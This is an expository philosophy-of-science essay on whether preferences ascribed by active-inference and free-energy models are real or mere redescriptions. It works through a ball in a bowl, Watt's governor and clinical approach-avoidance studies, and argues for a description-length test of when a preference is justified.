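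In two dimensions, the preference can leave out part of the ball's motion. Suppose a current in the oil carries the ball in circles around the bottom. The current never moves the ball up or down the bowl, so the density stays the same. A ball that circles would then have the same preference as one that doesn't, even though they move differently. The general equation in Aguilera and colleagues has a separate term for this circulation, called solenoidal flow, which a modeller has to specify in addition to the preference.

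The stronger test has to classify descriptions by their structure and ignore their vocabulary. Otherwise nothing could pass it, because a critic could take any description that uses preferences, rename the preference distribution "a table of weights", and have a rival of the same length. A description counts as using preferences if it ranks outcomes, specifies separately what each action would lead to, and derives the action from both, whatever its parts are called. The equation for the ball doesn't have this structure, since it gives the ball's next movement directly from its position. Adding options and predicted results would only make the description longer.

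### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a similar requirement without counting bits. Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat. On that stance, the thermostat closes the switch because it perceives the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65, and thinks closing the switch will warm it. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asks what could justify this explanation when a physical explanation of the same event is deeper and more precise.

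Bennett thinks that Dennett sometimes justified talk of beliefs and desires by pointing out that people often don't know the physical explanation. At other times Dennett sounded as if a stance needed no justification. Bennett's own answer is that such talk can bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. His unity condition says that it is legitimate only when it does so.

He imagines an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single rule from stimulus to movement covers everything it does, so nothing supports saying that it wants food. Another animal might seek food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Its situations and movements have nothing in common except that the situations offer some way to get food and the movements tend to get it. An observer who knows this can predict that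 the animal will go after a rabbit "somehow", without knowing which muscles it will use.

Bennett allows for error, because animals sometimes snap at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. The situation only has to resemble ones in which the movement would have brought food.

His condition translates fairly easily into bits. Suppose an animal meets twenty kinds of situation and has eight possible movements in each. Listing its movement for each situation takes 60 bits, and every new kind of situation adds three more. The statement "it does whatever brings food" stays the same length however many situations there are, provided the record already includes what brings food. If the animal has false beliefs, the observer must state those too, which reduces the saving. A thermostat has two situations and two movements, so its complete list takes only two bits, and stating a preference instead would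 save almost nothing.

The ball also fails Bennett's condition, because one short equation covers all its movements. Bennett treats the justification as a matter of degree, but he thinks some things have none at all. He also denies that the condition separates animals from artefacts, since a machine could satisfy it if its behaviour were varied enough in the right way.

### A goal for every system

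The ball's preference is obviously a description of the bowl, but modellers can ascribe goals to much more complicated systems just as easily. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves how little is required to ascribe them.

They consider systems that receive a sensor value and produce an action at each step. An interpreter imagines an environment for the system, with a success signal that may go off at any step and that the system cannot detect. The system's behaviour is optimal if no other behaviour would be more likely to set off the signal at least once. If so, the interpreter may treat the system as believing it is in this environment and aiming for success there. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

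Every system has some interpretation of this kind. The interpreter can imagine an environment in which the system can never succeed, so all its possible behaviours are equally good and its actual behaviour is optimal. This interpretation is uninformative, so McGregor and colleagues also ask when a goal makes a system's behaviour the only optimal one. They prove that such a goal exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses an action at random.

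Random systems fail because their behaviour can't be the only optimal one. A system that acts at random mixes other ways of behaving, and its chance of success is the weighted average of theirs. At least one of them must do at least as well as that average.

For a deterministic system, McGregor and colleagues construct a goal that the system is certain to achieve only if it acts exactly as it does. In the imagined environment, the success signal has a probability of 3/4 at each step while the system follows its actual behaviour, and zero after its first departure from it. The actual system is certain to succeed eventually, because its chance of no success after $n$ steps is $(1/4)^n$. A system that always departs at the third step has a 1 in 64 chance of never succeeding, so it does slightly worse. The value 3/4 is arbitrary, but it cannot be 1, because if success were certain at the start,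 the system could do anything afterwards without lowering its chances.

The ball can have such a goal too. Once the table stops shaking, the ball's motion is deterministic, and a modeller who divides time into small steps can say that the ball aims to roll to the bottom at exactly the speed it does, and that any other speed would make success impossible.

Like any preference invented to fit exactly what a system did, this degenerate goal is no shorter than the best direct description of the behaviour. Comparing it only with a list of what the system did would hide this problem. The hands of a clock move so regularly that "move like this clock or fail" is far shorter than a list of their positions, but it is no shorter than a rule describing how they move.

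McGregor and colleagues doubt that such a goal could usefully explain a real agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, they admit that their framework cannot yet show which interpretations are better or more natural, so it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution will come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or other resources.

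They also question whether behaviour can reveal, even in principle, which systems are agents. That doubt seems justified for any test that only checks whether some goal fits the behaviour, because some goal always does. It is much weaker for a test that also counts the bits needed to state the goal.

Limits on memory change the result about random systems. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who needs to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. He will leave too early if he always turns off, and stay on the motorway if he never does. His best strategy is to toss a fair coin at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. So for a driver with no memory, random behaviour can be the only optimal way to pursue a goal. Erratic behaviour alone therefore does not show that an animal has no goal.

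### One machine, several beliefs

A preference explains an action only together with beliefs about what the action will do, and interpreters have some freedom in choosing those beliefs too. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when an interpreter can assign a belief to each of a system's internal states so that, whenever an input changes the state, the belief changes as Bayes' rule requires.

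Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that keeps separate counts of two inputs, such as heads and tails. One interpretation is that the machine is estimating a coin's bias, which could have any value. Another is that it assumes the coin favours one side by 75% to 25% and is working out which side. After six heads and four tails, the machine expects another head with a probability of 58% under the first interpretation and 70% under the second. Both interpretations fit its internal workings perfectly, so nobody could choose between them by studying those workings more closely. Virgo and colleagues leave open that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, could settle the matter.

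This freedom has limits. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a machine with separate, countable states can pass from any state to any other on any input, an interpreter must assign the same belief to every state. The shaken ball is such a machine if the modeller records its position to the nearest millimetre and treats the shaking as noise, not as an input. The ball has a preference by Da Costa's definition, but its position cannot represent a belief that changes with experience.

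An older result from decision theory, the complete class theorem, also makes it easy to describe behaviour as rational. The statistician Abraham Wald published an early version in 1947. A decision rule is dominated if some other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Under suitable conditions, every rule that is not dominated minimises expected loss for some set of prior probabilities.

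Suppose carrying an umbrella is one unit of trouble, and getting caught in the rain without one is five. Always carrying an umbrella is the best policy for anyone who thinks the chance of rain is above 20%. If getting wet were only two units of trouble, the same policy would be best for anyone who thinks the chance is above 50%. An observer who sees only the umbrella cannot tell whether its owner expects rain or just hates getting wet.

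The theorem is less permissive than this suggests, because it excludes dominated rules and takes the losses as given. An observer who can also choose the losses can interpret many more rules as optimal. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* treats the theorem as related to its own results, but notes that the paper's framework has no obvious counterpart to the "states of nature" over which Wald's probabilities are defined.

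### Does the principle apply to everything?

Defenders of the free-energy principle accept its generality. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes it as "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to simulate a particular throw of a ball but which doesn't explain how to throw one. On this view, finding out whether a vole differs from a ball in a bowl requires particular models. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it also means that the principle alone is not enough to show that the vole's preference is more than a redescription.

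Aguilera and colleagues argue that the principle covers far fewer systems than its defenders suppose. Its usual derivation divides a system and its surroundings into internal, external, sensory and active states. The sensory and active states must form a Markov blanket, which means that once their values are known, the internal and external states carry no further information about each other. The derivation also assumes that there is no solenoidal flow between these groups of states. They tested these conditions in linear, weakly coupled systems, which are about the simplest that could meet them. The conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters and required system and surroundings to influence each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things.

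They found another problem even where the conditions hold: the derivation concerns the average direction in which states change, which may be a poor guide to what one system does over time. In their simulations, a path that followed the average drifted away from the system's actual path as small random errors added up, even when the noise was very weak. They compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises its offspring on average, which reveals little about what any one organism will do next.

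*Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (Ramstead and Sakthivadivel, 2022) comments on this critique. The later version of the principle in Friston and colleagues works with whole paths and no longer assumes that the system has a steady state, although it still needs a Markov blanket. If Aguilera and colleagues are right about the version they examined, that version is not trivially universal, because it fails for most systems. But this does not make preferences any rarer, because the derivation for the ball used only its steady density, without a Markov blanket or inference. Anything with such a density still gets a preference.

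Friston and colleagues separate a ball from an agent differently, by sorting things, which they call particles, into kinds. A particle must have internal states behind a blanket, so a ball described only by its position does not qualify. An inert particle has no active states through which its inside could affect the outside, so nobody could observe whether its internal states were inferring anything. They say this keeps the principle from implying panpsychism, the view that everything has a mind. Active particles do have active states. They count as conservative if their own states are practically free of random fluctuations, and some conservative particles are also "strange".

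In a strange particle, actions affect the internal states only by changing what the particle senses, so a model of what causes its sensations has to include its own actions. Friston and colleagues describe such a particle as inferring what it is doing, and suggest that it may be the right kind for describing sentient behaviour.

Their classification makes modelling one's own actions rarer than having a preference, but it doesn't make preferences rare, because they already describe conservative particles as seeking preferred sensations, and they mention an argument that everything large enough to see is conservative. Whether a particle is strange also depends on which of its parts influence which, and a very simple device can have the right connections. A thermostat's switch affects its metal strip only through the room's temperature. That arguably makes the thermostat a strange particle,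 yet two bits are enough to list everything it does.

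## The steam-engine governor: literal, instrumental and idealised readings

A ball in a bowl has a preference in the technical sense, but no part of it looks like a sense organ or a limb. A steam-engine governor is a harder case because engineers built it to respond to an engine's speed and correct it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Tim van Gelder made it famous as a device that does a clever job without representing anything. More recently, critics of the free-energy principle have used it to ask whether an active inference model describes what a system really does.

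### How the governor works

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine's speed fairly steady, even though the pistons push unevenly and the load changes as the machines the engine drives start and stop. The engine turns a heavy flywheel, which is geared to a vertical spindle with two metal balls hanging from it on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. As it slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

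Let $\psi$ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, and $\omega$ the speed of the flywheel. The engine's turning force, or torque, is $k\cos\psi$, so it falls as the arms rise. If the load resists with torque $G$, and $I$ is the flywheel's moment of inertia (its resistance to changes of speed), then

$$I\,\frac{d\omega}{dt} = k\cos\psi - G$$

The speed is steady when the arms are at the angle $\psi_0$ for which $\cos\psi_0 = G/k$. The balls stay at that angle only if the square of the spindle's speed is $g/(l\cos\psi_0)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $l$ is the length of the arms.

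Suppose the arms are 30 centimetres long and the load takes half the engine's maximum torque. The arms settle at 60 degrees and the spindle turns about 77 times a minute. If the load rises to 60% of the maximum, the arms settle at 53 degrees and the spindle turns about 70 times a minute. So the governor limits changes in speed but does not keep the speed constant.

Near the balance point, engineers usually replace the cosine with a straight line:

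$$\frac{d\omega}{dt} \approx -\frac{k\sin\psi_0}{I}\,(\psi-\psi_0)$$

For a 7-degree error like the one in the example, this is off by only about 4%. Separate equations describe how the balls swing under gravity, rotation and friction.

Van Gelder used the governor to argue against the view that thinking is computation. A computer doing the same job would measure the flywheel's speed, work out a correction and then adjust the valve. The governor does all this at once and continuously, without symbols. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that the main reason people are reluctant to say the arms represent the speed is that every part of the governor acts on the next by force.

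### The governor as an active inference agent

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, wrote an active inference model that reproduces the straight-line equation for the engine. They treat the governor as if it were an agent. It observes the angle of its arms, acts by opening and closing the valve, and aims for the angle $\psi_0$. The state of the engine, $x$, is hidden from it. Their generative model has two parts:

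$$\psi = x + z \qquad\qquad x' = -\alpha\,(x-\psi_0) + w$$

According to this model, the observed angle is the hidden state plus noise $z$, and the hidden state drifts back to $\psi_0$ at a rate set by $\alpha$, apart from random disturbances $w$. The preferred angle therefore enters the model as the angle the agent expects anyway.

Both kinds of noise follow normal distributions, with precisions $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$. Baltieri and colleagues approximate the free energy by working with a single best estimate of the hidden state, $\mu$, in place of a whole distribution. Near equilibrium, and leaving out a constant, it comes to

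$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi_z(\psi-\mu)^2 + \pi_w\alpha^2(\mu-\psi_0)^2\big]$$

The agent thus has two errors to keep small: the gap between what it observes and what it estimates, and the gap between its estimate and the preferred angle. It can lower $F$ by changing its estimate, which counts as perception, or by changing the observed angle, which counts as action. The rule for action is

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -k_a\,\frac{\partial\psi}{\partial a}\,\pi_z\,(\psi-\mu)$$

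where $k_a$ is a learning rate and $\partial\psi/\partial a$ is how much the angle responds to the action. Another learning rate, $k_p$, sets how fast the estimate changes.

If the arms are too high, the agent could either revise its estimate or bring the arms down. The value of $\alpha$ determines which it does. Suppose both precisions are 1 and the arms are 5 degrees too high (this example is not from Baltieri and colleagues). If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the estimate rises by 4.95 degrees, which leaves almost no error to act on. If $\alpha$ is 10, the estimate rises by only 0.05 degrees, and the remaining 4.95 degrees drive the action. Baltieri and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is very large, so the estimate stays at $\psi_0$ whatever the agent observes. Klein asks why a system would act on a prediction when it could revise it. In this model, it acts because the modellers chose a value of $\alpha$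 that prevents revision.

They then set $k_a$ to 1, $\pi_z$ to $k/I$ and $\partial\psi/\partial a$ to $\sin\psi_0$. Any positive value of $\partial\psi/\partial a$ would give stable feedback, and they say they picked this one for convenience. The rule for action becomes

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx -\frac{k\sin\psi_0}{I}\,(\psi-\psi_0)$$

which is the straight-line equation for the engine. The action, which they introduced as the opening of the valve, now changes exactly as the engine's speed does. They do not re-derive the equations for the swing of the balls, so a full prediction still needs those from ordinary mechanics.

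| Symbol | In the engine | In the active inference model |
|---|---|---|
| $\psi$ | Angle of the arms | Observation |
| $\psi_0$ | Angle at which torque balances the load | Preferred observation |
| $k/I$ | Torque constant divided by the flywheel's inertia | Precision of the agent's sensing |
| $\sin\psi_0$ | How steeply torque changes with the angle | Effect of action on the observation |
| $\mu$, $\alpha$, $\pi_w$, $k_p$ | Nothing | Estimate, rate of return, precision of the disturbances, speed of learning |

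### What the preference adds

The straight-line equation has two parameters, $\psi_0$ and the coefficient in front of the error. The active inference model starts with seven: $\psi_0$, $\alpha$, two precisions, two learning rates and the effect of action. At ten bits each, the straight-line equation takes 20 bits and the active inference model takes 70, yet after the simplifications their predictions are identical. Some of the seven can be stated in fewer bits, since $\alpha$ only has to be large, but the full model's description is still longer. Its advantage over the best rival is therefore negative. If the modeller keeps only the final equation, the advantage is zero, as it was when the shape of the bowl was renamed a preference.

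Some of the names are also misleading. Because $\pi_z$ equals $k/I$, fitting a flywheel with twice the inertia doubles the variance of the agent's sensory noise, although the balls and arms are unchanged. The precision of the preference, $\pi_w\alpha^2$, is a poor measure of how much the governor "cares", because it hardly affects behaviour once it is large. In the example with the arms 5 degrees too high, raising $\alpha$ from 10 to 20 makes the preference four times as precise but the correction less than 1% stronger. Doubling the precision of sensing almost doubles the correction.

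The preferred angle is also odd because it depends on the load. When the load in the earlier example rises, $\psi_0$ falls from 60 to 53 degrees. An engineer would say the engine is now running 9% too slowly, but in the model the agent has exactly what it prefers. To predict from this preference where the arms will settle, we must first work out $\psi_0$ from the torque and the load, and by then the ordinary equation has already given the answer.

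*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) says that an observer can regard the governor as *being* a model of its environment, but that the governor does not *have* a model that it uses for inference. A researcher may say that a system has a model if this hypothesis leads to new, testable predictions. The governor model could have produced one, because with a moderate value of $\alpha$ the agent's estimate would take time to adjust, and its corrections would change in the meantime. Making $\alpha$ very large removes this effect, and with it the only prediction that did not already follow from the engineer's equation.

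### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett, who is willing to take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, defines believers broadly. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) counts as a believer any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from that stance. The governor is reliable, but there is little to predict, because the valve just closes when the engine speeds up and opens when it slows down.

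Dennett finds the intentional stance useful even for lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. If useful predictions were enough to make a preference real, lightning would have real preferences, so the middle position needs a stricter test than usefulness.

It is also unclear what a simple regulator's states are about. Dennett points out that, with small changes to its connections, the mechanism in a thermostat could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagines giving the thermostat more sources of information about the room's temperature, such as whether people are shivering, and more ways to control that temperature, such as buying fuel. As the connections multiply, the same internal states would suit fewer other jobs, and the case for saying they are about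 the room's warmth gets stronger.

The governor's preference is vague in the same way. Baltieri and colleagues note that the arm angle always rises with the engine's speed, so it makes no difference which of the two we take the agent to control. An observer could just as well ascribe a preference for a certain valve opening. A more capable regulator might also read a speed gauge, listen to the engine, apply a brake and call for more coal. If one of its arms bent, so that the angle no longer matched the speed, it could ignore the arms and go on correcting the speed. That would be good evidence that it preferred a certain speed.

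The same additions would help the preference pass both the description-length test and Bennett's unity condition, because "it keeps the spindle at 77 turns a minute" would cover the responses to every gauge and every fault.

A university course page, *The intentional stance*, reproduces Dennett's reply to the view that beliefs exist only in the eye of the beholder. He imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that can be described only from the intentional stance. But Martians who had the engineer's equations for an ordinary governor would not miss any such patterns.

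### Does the governor have a model?

Baltieri and colleagues think that looking for their generative model inside a governor is a category mistake. The noise terms and the large value of $\alpha$ express an observer's uncertainty and assumptions, and are not parts of the machine. Physicists use Coulomb's law without supposing that an electron calculates its distance from another electron. The choice of agent is also arbitrary, since a modeller could equally treat the engine as an agent that controls what it observes of the governor. They still value active inference as a common language for control theory, psychology and neuroscience.

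Their argument about the governor convincingly shows that a system can fit an active inference model without using one. This is a good reason to be cautious about claiming that brains use one. The argument does not show that brains lack such a model, because a system that fits the model might also contain machinery that carries out the calculation.

Bruineberg and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, ask the same kind of question about Markov blankets, the states that separate a system from its surroundings. They distinguish literalism, realism and instrumentalism. A literalist believes the world itself consists of the nodes and arrows in the model. A realist claims only that the blanket in the model corresponds directly and non-arbitrarily to a real boundary. An instrumentalist regards the blanket as just a tool for the scientist.

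A literalist about the governor's preference would expect to find a probability distribution in the machine. A realist would look for a real feature that corresponds to each term. They would find one for $\pi_z$, but only because the modellers set it equal to $k/I$, a ratio that has nothing to do with sensing. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that mathematics alone cannot justify realism about blankets, and that nobody has yet supplied the further argument that realism needs. The governor supports their view, since its mathematics is correct and the realist reading is still weak.

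They consider instrumentalism less problematic than the other two but also less interesting. Colombo (2022), in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, sketches replies on behalf of literalists and realists, and argues that instrumentalism is more interesting and more contentious than that. Calling something a useful tool doesn't explain why some tools work better than others. The electrician's remark about lightning and a good prediction of what a friend will do are both useful, but they are very different achievements.

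Van Es (2021), in *Tools for Thought*, defends instrumentalism by separating a scientist's model of a living thing from a model that the living thing uses. He finds that writers on the free-energy principle often move from one to the other without noticing. They represent a feature of an organism with a mathematical term, show that this term equals another, and conclude that the organism does what the second term describes. Someone reasoning this way about the governor would write the engine's torque as an equation, show that it equals a step that lowers free energy, and conclude that the governor is trying to lower its free energy. The equality shows only that a modeller can write the torque in two ways.

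Van Es still accepts that the statistical relations between an organism and its surroundings are real, and calls his position "model-instrumentalism, covariation-realism". The governor's arms vary with the engine's speed, as a tree's rings vary with its age, but the rings are not the tree's model of its age.

Van Es also objects that realists would have to find models almost everywhere, including in pairs of pendulum clocks and parts of the World Wide Web. A realist might reply that living things really use their models, while pendulums only behave as if they did. Van Es calls this reply ad hoc unless someone gives a principled reason for drawing the line there. For preferences, at least, the advantage over the best rival is such a reason, because it can distinguish a pendulum from a vole without assuming that living things are special.

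### Idealised models and exact ones

In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson defend realism against van Es, Bruineberg and other instrumentalists. They say that these critics commit a fallacy by inferring instrumentalism from the fact that a model is not literally true of its target. Scientific realists have always accepted simplified models. Galileo reasoned about frictionless planes, and no real engine is a Carnot engine, the ideal heat engine of thermodynamics, yet both idealisations taught physicists something true about the world. Free energy could likewise be an abstract device in a model that is partly or approximately true of an organism.

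They are right that the inference is a fallacy, but the governor model has a different fault from the one they excuse. An idealisation such as a frictionless plane omits friction, and restoring it improves the predictions. The governor model adds an estimate and its uncertainties, then makes $\alpha$ so large that they have no effect. A moderate $\alpha$ would let them have an effect, but would make the model match the engineer's equation less well. If a real engine responded late, perhaps because steam takes time to fill the cylinder, an engineer could add that delay without mentioning estimates.

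These realists hold that similarity connects a model to its target. They accept the philosopher Ronald Giere's point that anything is similar to anything else in some way, so a modeller has to say in which respects and to what degree. Description length is one way to specify both for preferences. The relevant respect is the record of behaviour, and the number of bits saved measures the degree of similarity.

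In a shorter account of the same paper, Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff say that the success of active inference models of eye movements is evidence for realism. One such study combined eye-tracking with magnetic recordings of brain activity while people crossed out dots. It found that the coupling between two attention networks changed as the participants looked around the scene. This is reasonable evidence that the model captured something about those networks. Showing that the participants' prior preferences were real would also require a comparison with models that had no such preferences.

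Ramstead and colleagues defend the free-energy principle against the charge that it confuses the map (the scientist's model) with the territory (the thing modelled). They describe the principle as a way for scientists to map systems that themselves act like maps, in that they keep track of their surroundings. On their account, scientists can do this without assuming that the systems literally perform inference. Ramstead and colleagues use "inference" to mean only that some of a system's states estimate others. The governor easily meets this condition, because anyone who knows the angle of its arms in steady running can calculate the engine's speed.

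That definition clears them of confusion, but it is too broad to help pick out the systems that have preferences. They accept that a system's surroundings also model the system, so the engine would be estimating the governor too. They also say that nobody can falsify the principle itself, only the particular models people build with it, and that specifying those models is most of the work. A pattern realist can agree with all of this and then ask, for each model, whether including preferences is justified.

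In a symposium on Kirchhoff's book *The Idealized Mind*, Friston goes further and says that an "as if" description can be exact. An astronomer can describe the moon's orbit exactly by treating the moon as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, because its craters matter only to someone who wants to land there. He says that the activity of large groups of neurons can likewise be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale.

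In *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff agrees that an exact description is possible but says it holds only under idealised conditions. He compares it to Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one side of a U-shaped hollow will climb to the same height on the other side. No actual ball does this, because of friction and air resistance.

The governor example suggests that exactness matters less to this dispute than either of them implies. After the simplifications, the equation for action and the linear equation for the engine are exactly the same, yet the preference is still redundant. Exactly equivalent descriptions fit the data equally well, so one can be shorter overall only if its model takes fewer bits to state. If Friston is right about neurons, describing them as inferring will predict their activity no better than the best physical description at the same scale, so it would have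 to be simpler to be the better description. It may well be simpler, since the physics of a large group of neurons is far more complicated than that of a governor, but the equivalence alone does not show that it is.

### A stored target and a real pattern

No published work seems to apply Dennett's real patterns directly to prior preferences. The view examined here, which may be called pattern realism, combines Dennett on patterns, Bennett on when talk of beliefs and desires is justified, the statistics of description length, and active inference, which supplies the preferences. Gładziejewski comes close by discussing real patterns together with the predictive mind, but his subject is the everyday world that people perceive.

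Pattern realists agree with instrumentalists about the governor, because attributing a preference to it does not shorten the best description of it. But they hold that when a preference does shorten the best description of a system, it is a fact about that system, whether or not anyone finds it useful. Kirchhoff and his colleagues defend a realist interpretation of free-energy models in general, whereas pattern realists take no position on the free-energy principle as a whole and could accept one preference in a model while rejecting another.

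Replacing Watt's governor with a small computer shows the difference from the literal reading. The computer reads the speed of the spindle many times a second, compares it with a stored target of 77 turns a minute, and moves the valve. Here a literalist has a good case, because an engineer can find the target in the computer's memory, and the engine speeds up if an operator changes it to 90.

Yet attributing a preference to the computer saves no more bits than attributing one to the governor. An engineer can write an equation that gives the valve's movement directly from the difference between the target and the speed. This equation predicts the effect of changing the target just as well as a model in which the computer considers several actions and chooses the one whose result it prefers.

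A pattern realist can deny that a machine has a preference even when its goal is stored in its memory as a number. On this view, the stored number is real, but the design stance already covers it as a setting, and calling it a preference doesn't help us predict anything more. This may seem perverse, because it gives up the natural idea that storing a goal is enough for having one. But it is consistent with allowing that a vole has a real preference without a stored number.

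## A person choosing under conflict: preferences fitted to behaviour

A governor corrects one quantity, so a single equation describes its behaviour. People often have to give up one thing to get another, and the trades they make are evidence of how much they value each. *Greater decision uncertainty characterizes a transdiagnostic patient sample during approach-avoidance conflict* (Smith, Kirlic and colleagues, 2021) fitted an active inference model to each person's trades. Together with later studies from the same institute in Tulsa, it has estimated numerical preferences for nearly a thousand people.

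### Points against unpleasant pictures

Each participant sees an avatar on a runway and has four seconds to move it to one of nine positions. In most trials, a sun at one end stands for a pleasant picture and sound, and a cloud at the other stands for an unpleasant pair, such as an image of violence with screaming. A red bar at each end shows how many points come with that outcome. If the avatar is beside the cloud, the participant has a 90% chance of getting the cloud's outcome and a 10% chance of the sun's. Each step towards the sun shifts these chances by ten percentage points.

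The task has sixty trials, twelve of each of five types. In three types, the cloud comes with two, four or six points and the sun with none. In another, neither end offers points. In the last, both ends have a sun and one of them also offers two points. The points earn no extra money.

The model gives every outcome a value in nats, and a softmax turns these values into the prior preference. Smith and colleagues set the pleasant picture at 0 and each point at 1, then estimate each person's emotion conflict (EC), which is how far below 0 the unpleasant picture lies. The cloud with four points is therefore worth 4 − EC. They also estimate decision uncertainty, the inverse of policy precision. People with higher decision uncertainty choose less consistently.

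Participants can see the trial type and their own position, so they have no hidden state to find out about. In that case the risk and ambiguity terms of expected free energy add up to something simple. If the cloud offers $k$ points and the chosen position gives it a probability $p$, then

$$G = \text{constant} - p\,(k - \mathrm{EC})$$

Someone with an EC of 3 does best by going all the way to the cloud when it offers four or six points, and all the way to the sun when the cloud offers only two. The best position is always one end of the runway, unless $k$ equals EC. The model can therefore explain a stop in the middle only as uncertainty, even if the person meant it as a compromise.

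In an appendix, Smith and colleagues also tried to estimate how much each person valued a point. They could not recover this number from simulated data, because only the value of the pictures relative to the points affects behaviour. Doubling every value and halving the precision leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. So a person who cared little about either pictures or points would appear highly uncertain in the analysis.

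### Patients and controls

The first sample contained 59 healthy controls, 260 people with depression or anxiety disorders and 159 with substance use disorders. Smith, Lavalley and colleagues (2023), in *Elevated decision uncertainty and reduced avoidance drives*, repeated the analysis with 480 new people, following a plan they had registered in advance. Mehta, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Mechanisms of Approach-Avoidance Conflict Predictively Differentiate Between Affective and Substance Use Disorders*, analysed a second visit by 287 of the 480 a year later. The averages in this second sample were:

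| | Healthy controls | Depression or anxiety | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first visit | 97 | 208 | 175 |
| EC, first visit | 3.53 | 2.97 | 1.70 |
| EC, a year later | 3.75 | 2.90 | 1.75 |
| Decision uncertainty, first visit | 3.96 | 4.14 | 5.26 |
| Decision uncertainty, a year later | 3.22 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

The average control would need four points to make an unpleasant picture worthwhile, while the average person in the substance use group would need only two. At the first visit this gap was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large. But people within each group varied widely, and the standard deviation among controls was as big as their mean. The depression and anxiety group differed clearly from controls only among women, by 0.42 standard deviations, and no two groups differed among men.

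The results for decision uncertainty were less consistent. Both patient groups had higher values than controls in the first sample, but only the substance use group did in the second, by 0.28 standard deviations. That difference disappeared when Smith and colleagues adjusted for reading scores, which they used as a rough measure of intellectual functioning.

The anxious and depressed patients avoided the pictures less than controls did, which was surprising because clinicians often see too much avoidance in such patients. Mehta and colleagues suggest that healthy people may put their own comfort ahead of a few worthless points. They also suggest that patients may react less to unpleasant pictures, hate missing a reward, or chase points because they think the experimenters want them to. EC cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it is only an exchange rate between pictures and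 points.

The exchange rate is fairly stable over time, though. Smith, Kirlic and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term stability of computational parameters during approach-avoidance conflict*, retested 325 people from the first sample after a year. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if people keep exactly the same relative standing and about 0 if their earlier standing makes no difference. It was 0.52 for EC and 0.46 for decision uncertainty. In the second sample, the figures were 0.70 and 0.57. For thirty healthy people who repeated the task after two or three weeks, they were 0.84 and 0.54.

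### Model evidence as description length

To decide how many parameters to use, Smith and colleagues compared models by their Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model gives to the whole record of choices before anyone has estimated its parameters. The negative logarithm of this probability is the number of bits that an ideal code needs for the record. If $D$ is the record, $M$ the model and $\theta$ its parameters, the bits divide into two parts:

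$$-\log_2 P(D \mid M) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 P(D \mid \theta)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P(\theta \mid D)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big]$$

The average is over the parameter values that remain plausible given the data. The first part is the length of the description of the choices when the receiver already knows the parameters. The second is the length of the description of the parameters, measured by how far the data move them from what the modeller assumed beforehand. Statisticians describe the same sum, with the signs reversed, as accuracy minus complexity. The sum matches the total description length $L(D \mid M) + L(M)$, except that it leaves out the bits needed to state the model's equations.

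For example, if the data narrow a parameter to an eighth of the range of values the modeller had thought equally likely, stating it takes three bits. In the Tulsa studies, EC starts at 2, with a fixed penalty for moving it. Raising it to 4 for a particular person adds about 1.4 bits, so the move is justified only if it raises the log probability of her choices by at least that much.

With many observations, each parameter takes roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits to specify, where $n$ is the number of choices. In an invented case, a person makes 200 choices between two options, so each parameter takes about 3.8 bits. One model explains the choices by a preference with three parameters and gives each actual choice a probability of 0.8. A stimulus-response table, without using preferences, lists how often the person takes the first option in each of twelve situations. It fits slightly better,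 at 0.82.

| Description | Bits for the parameters | Bits for the choices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Preference, three parameters | 11.5 | 64.4 | 76 |
| Stimulus-response table, twelve parameters | 45.9 | 57.3 | 103 |

The preference model gives a total description about 27 bits shorter than the table's, even though the table predicts more accurately. Stating the model's equations could reduce this advantage for one person, but a researcher with 480 participants has to state them only once.

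The preference's lead also depends on how many choices are recorded. The table saves 0.036 bits more per choice than the preference does, so it would overtake the preference after about 1,300 choices. A defender of the preference would then have to find out what the table captures that the preference misses.

Smith and colleagues made a narrower comparison, between their model and a version with no parameter for decision uncertainty. The fuller model performed decisively better, which shows that people differ in how consistently they choose. Because both versions include EC, the comparison does not test whether a preference is needed at all.

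### Could a simpler rule do as well?

The second sample's choices matched the model's most probable position in 75% of trials at the first visit. Picking one of the nine positions at random would be expected to match in 11%. A fairer baseline would also choose between the two ends of the runway, because the model's most probable position is almost always one of them.

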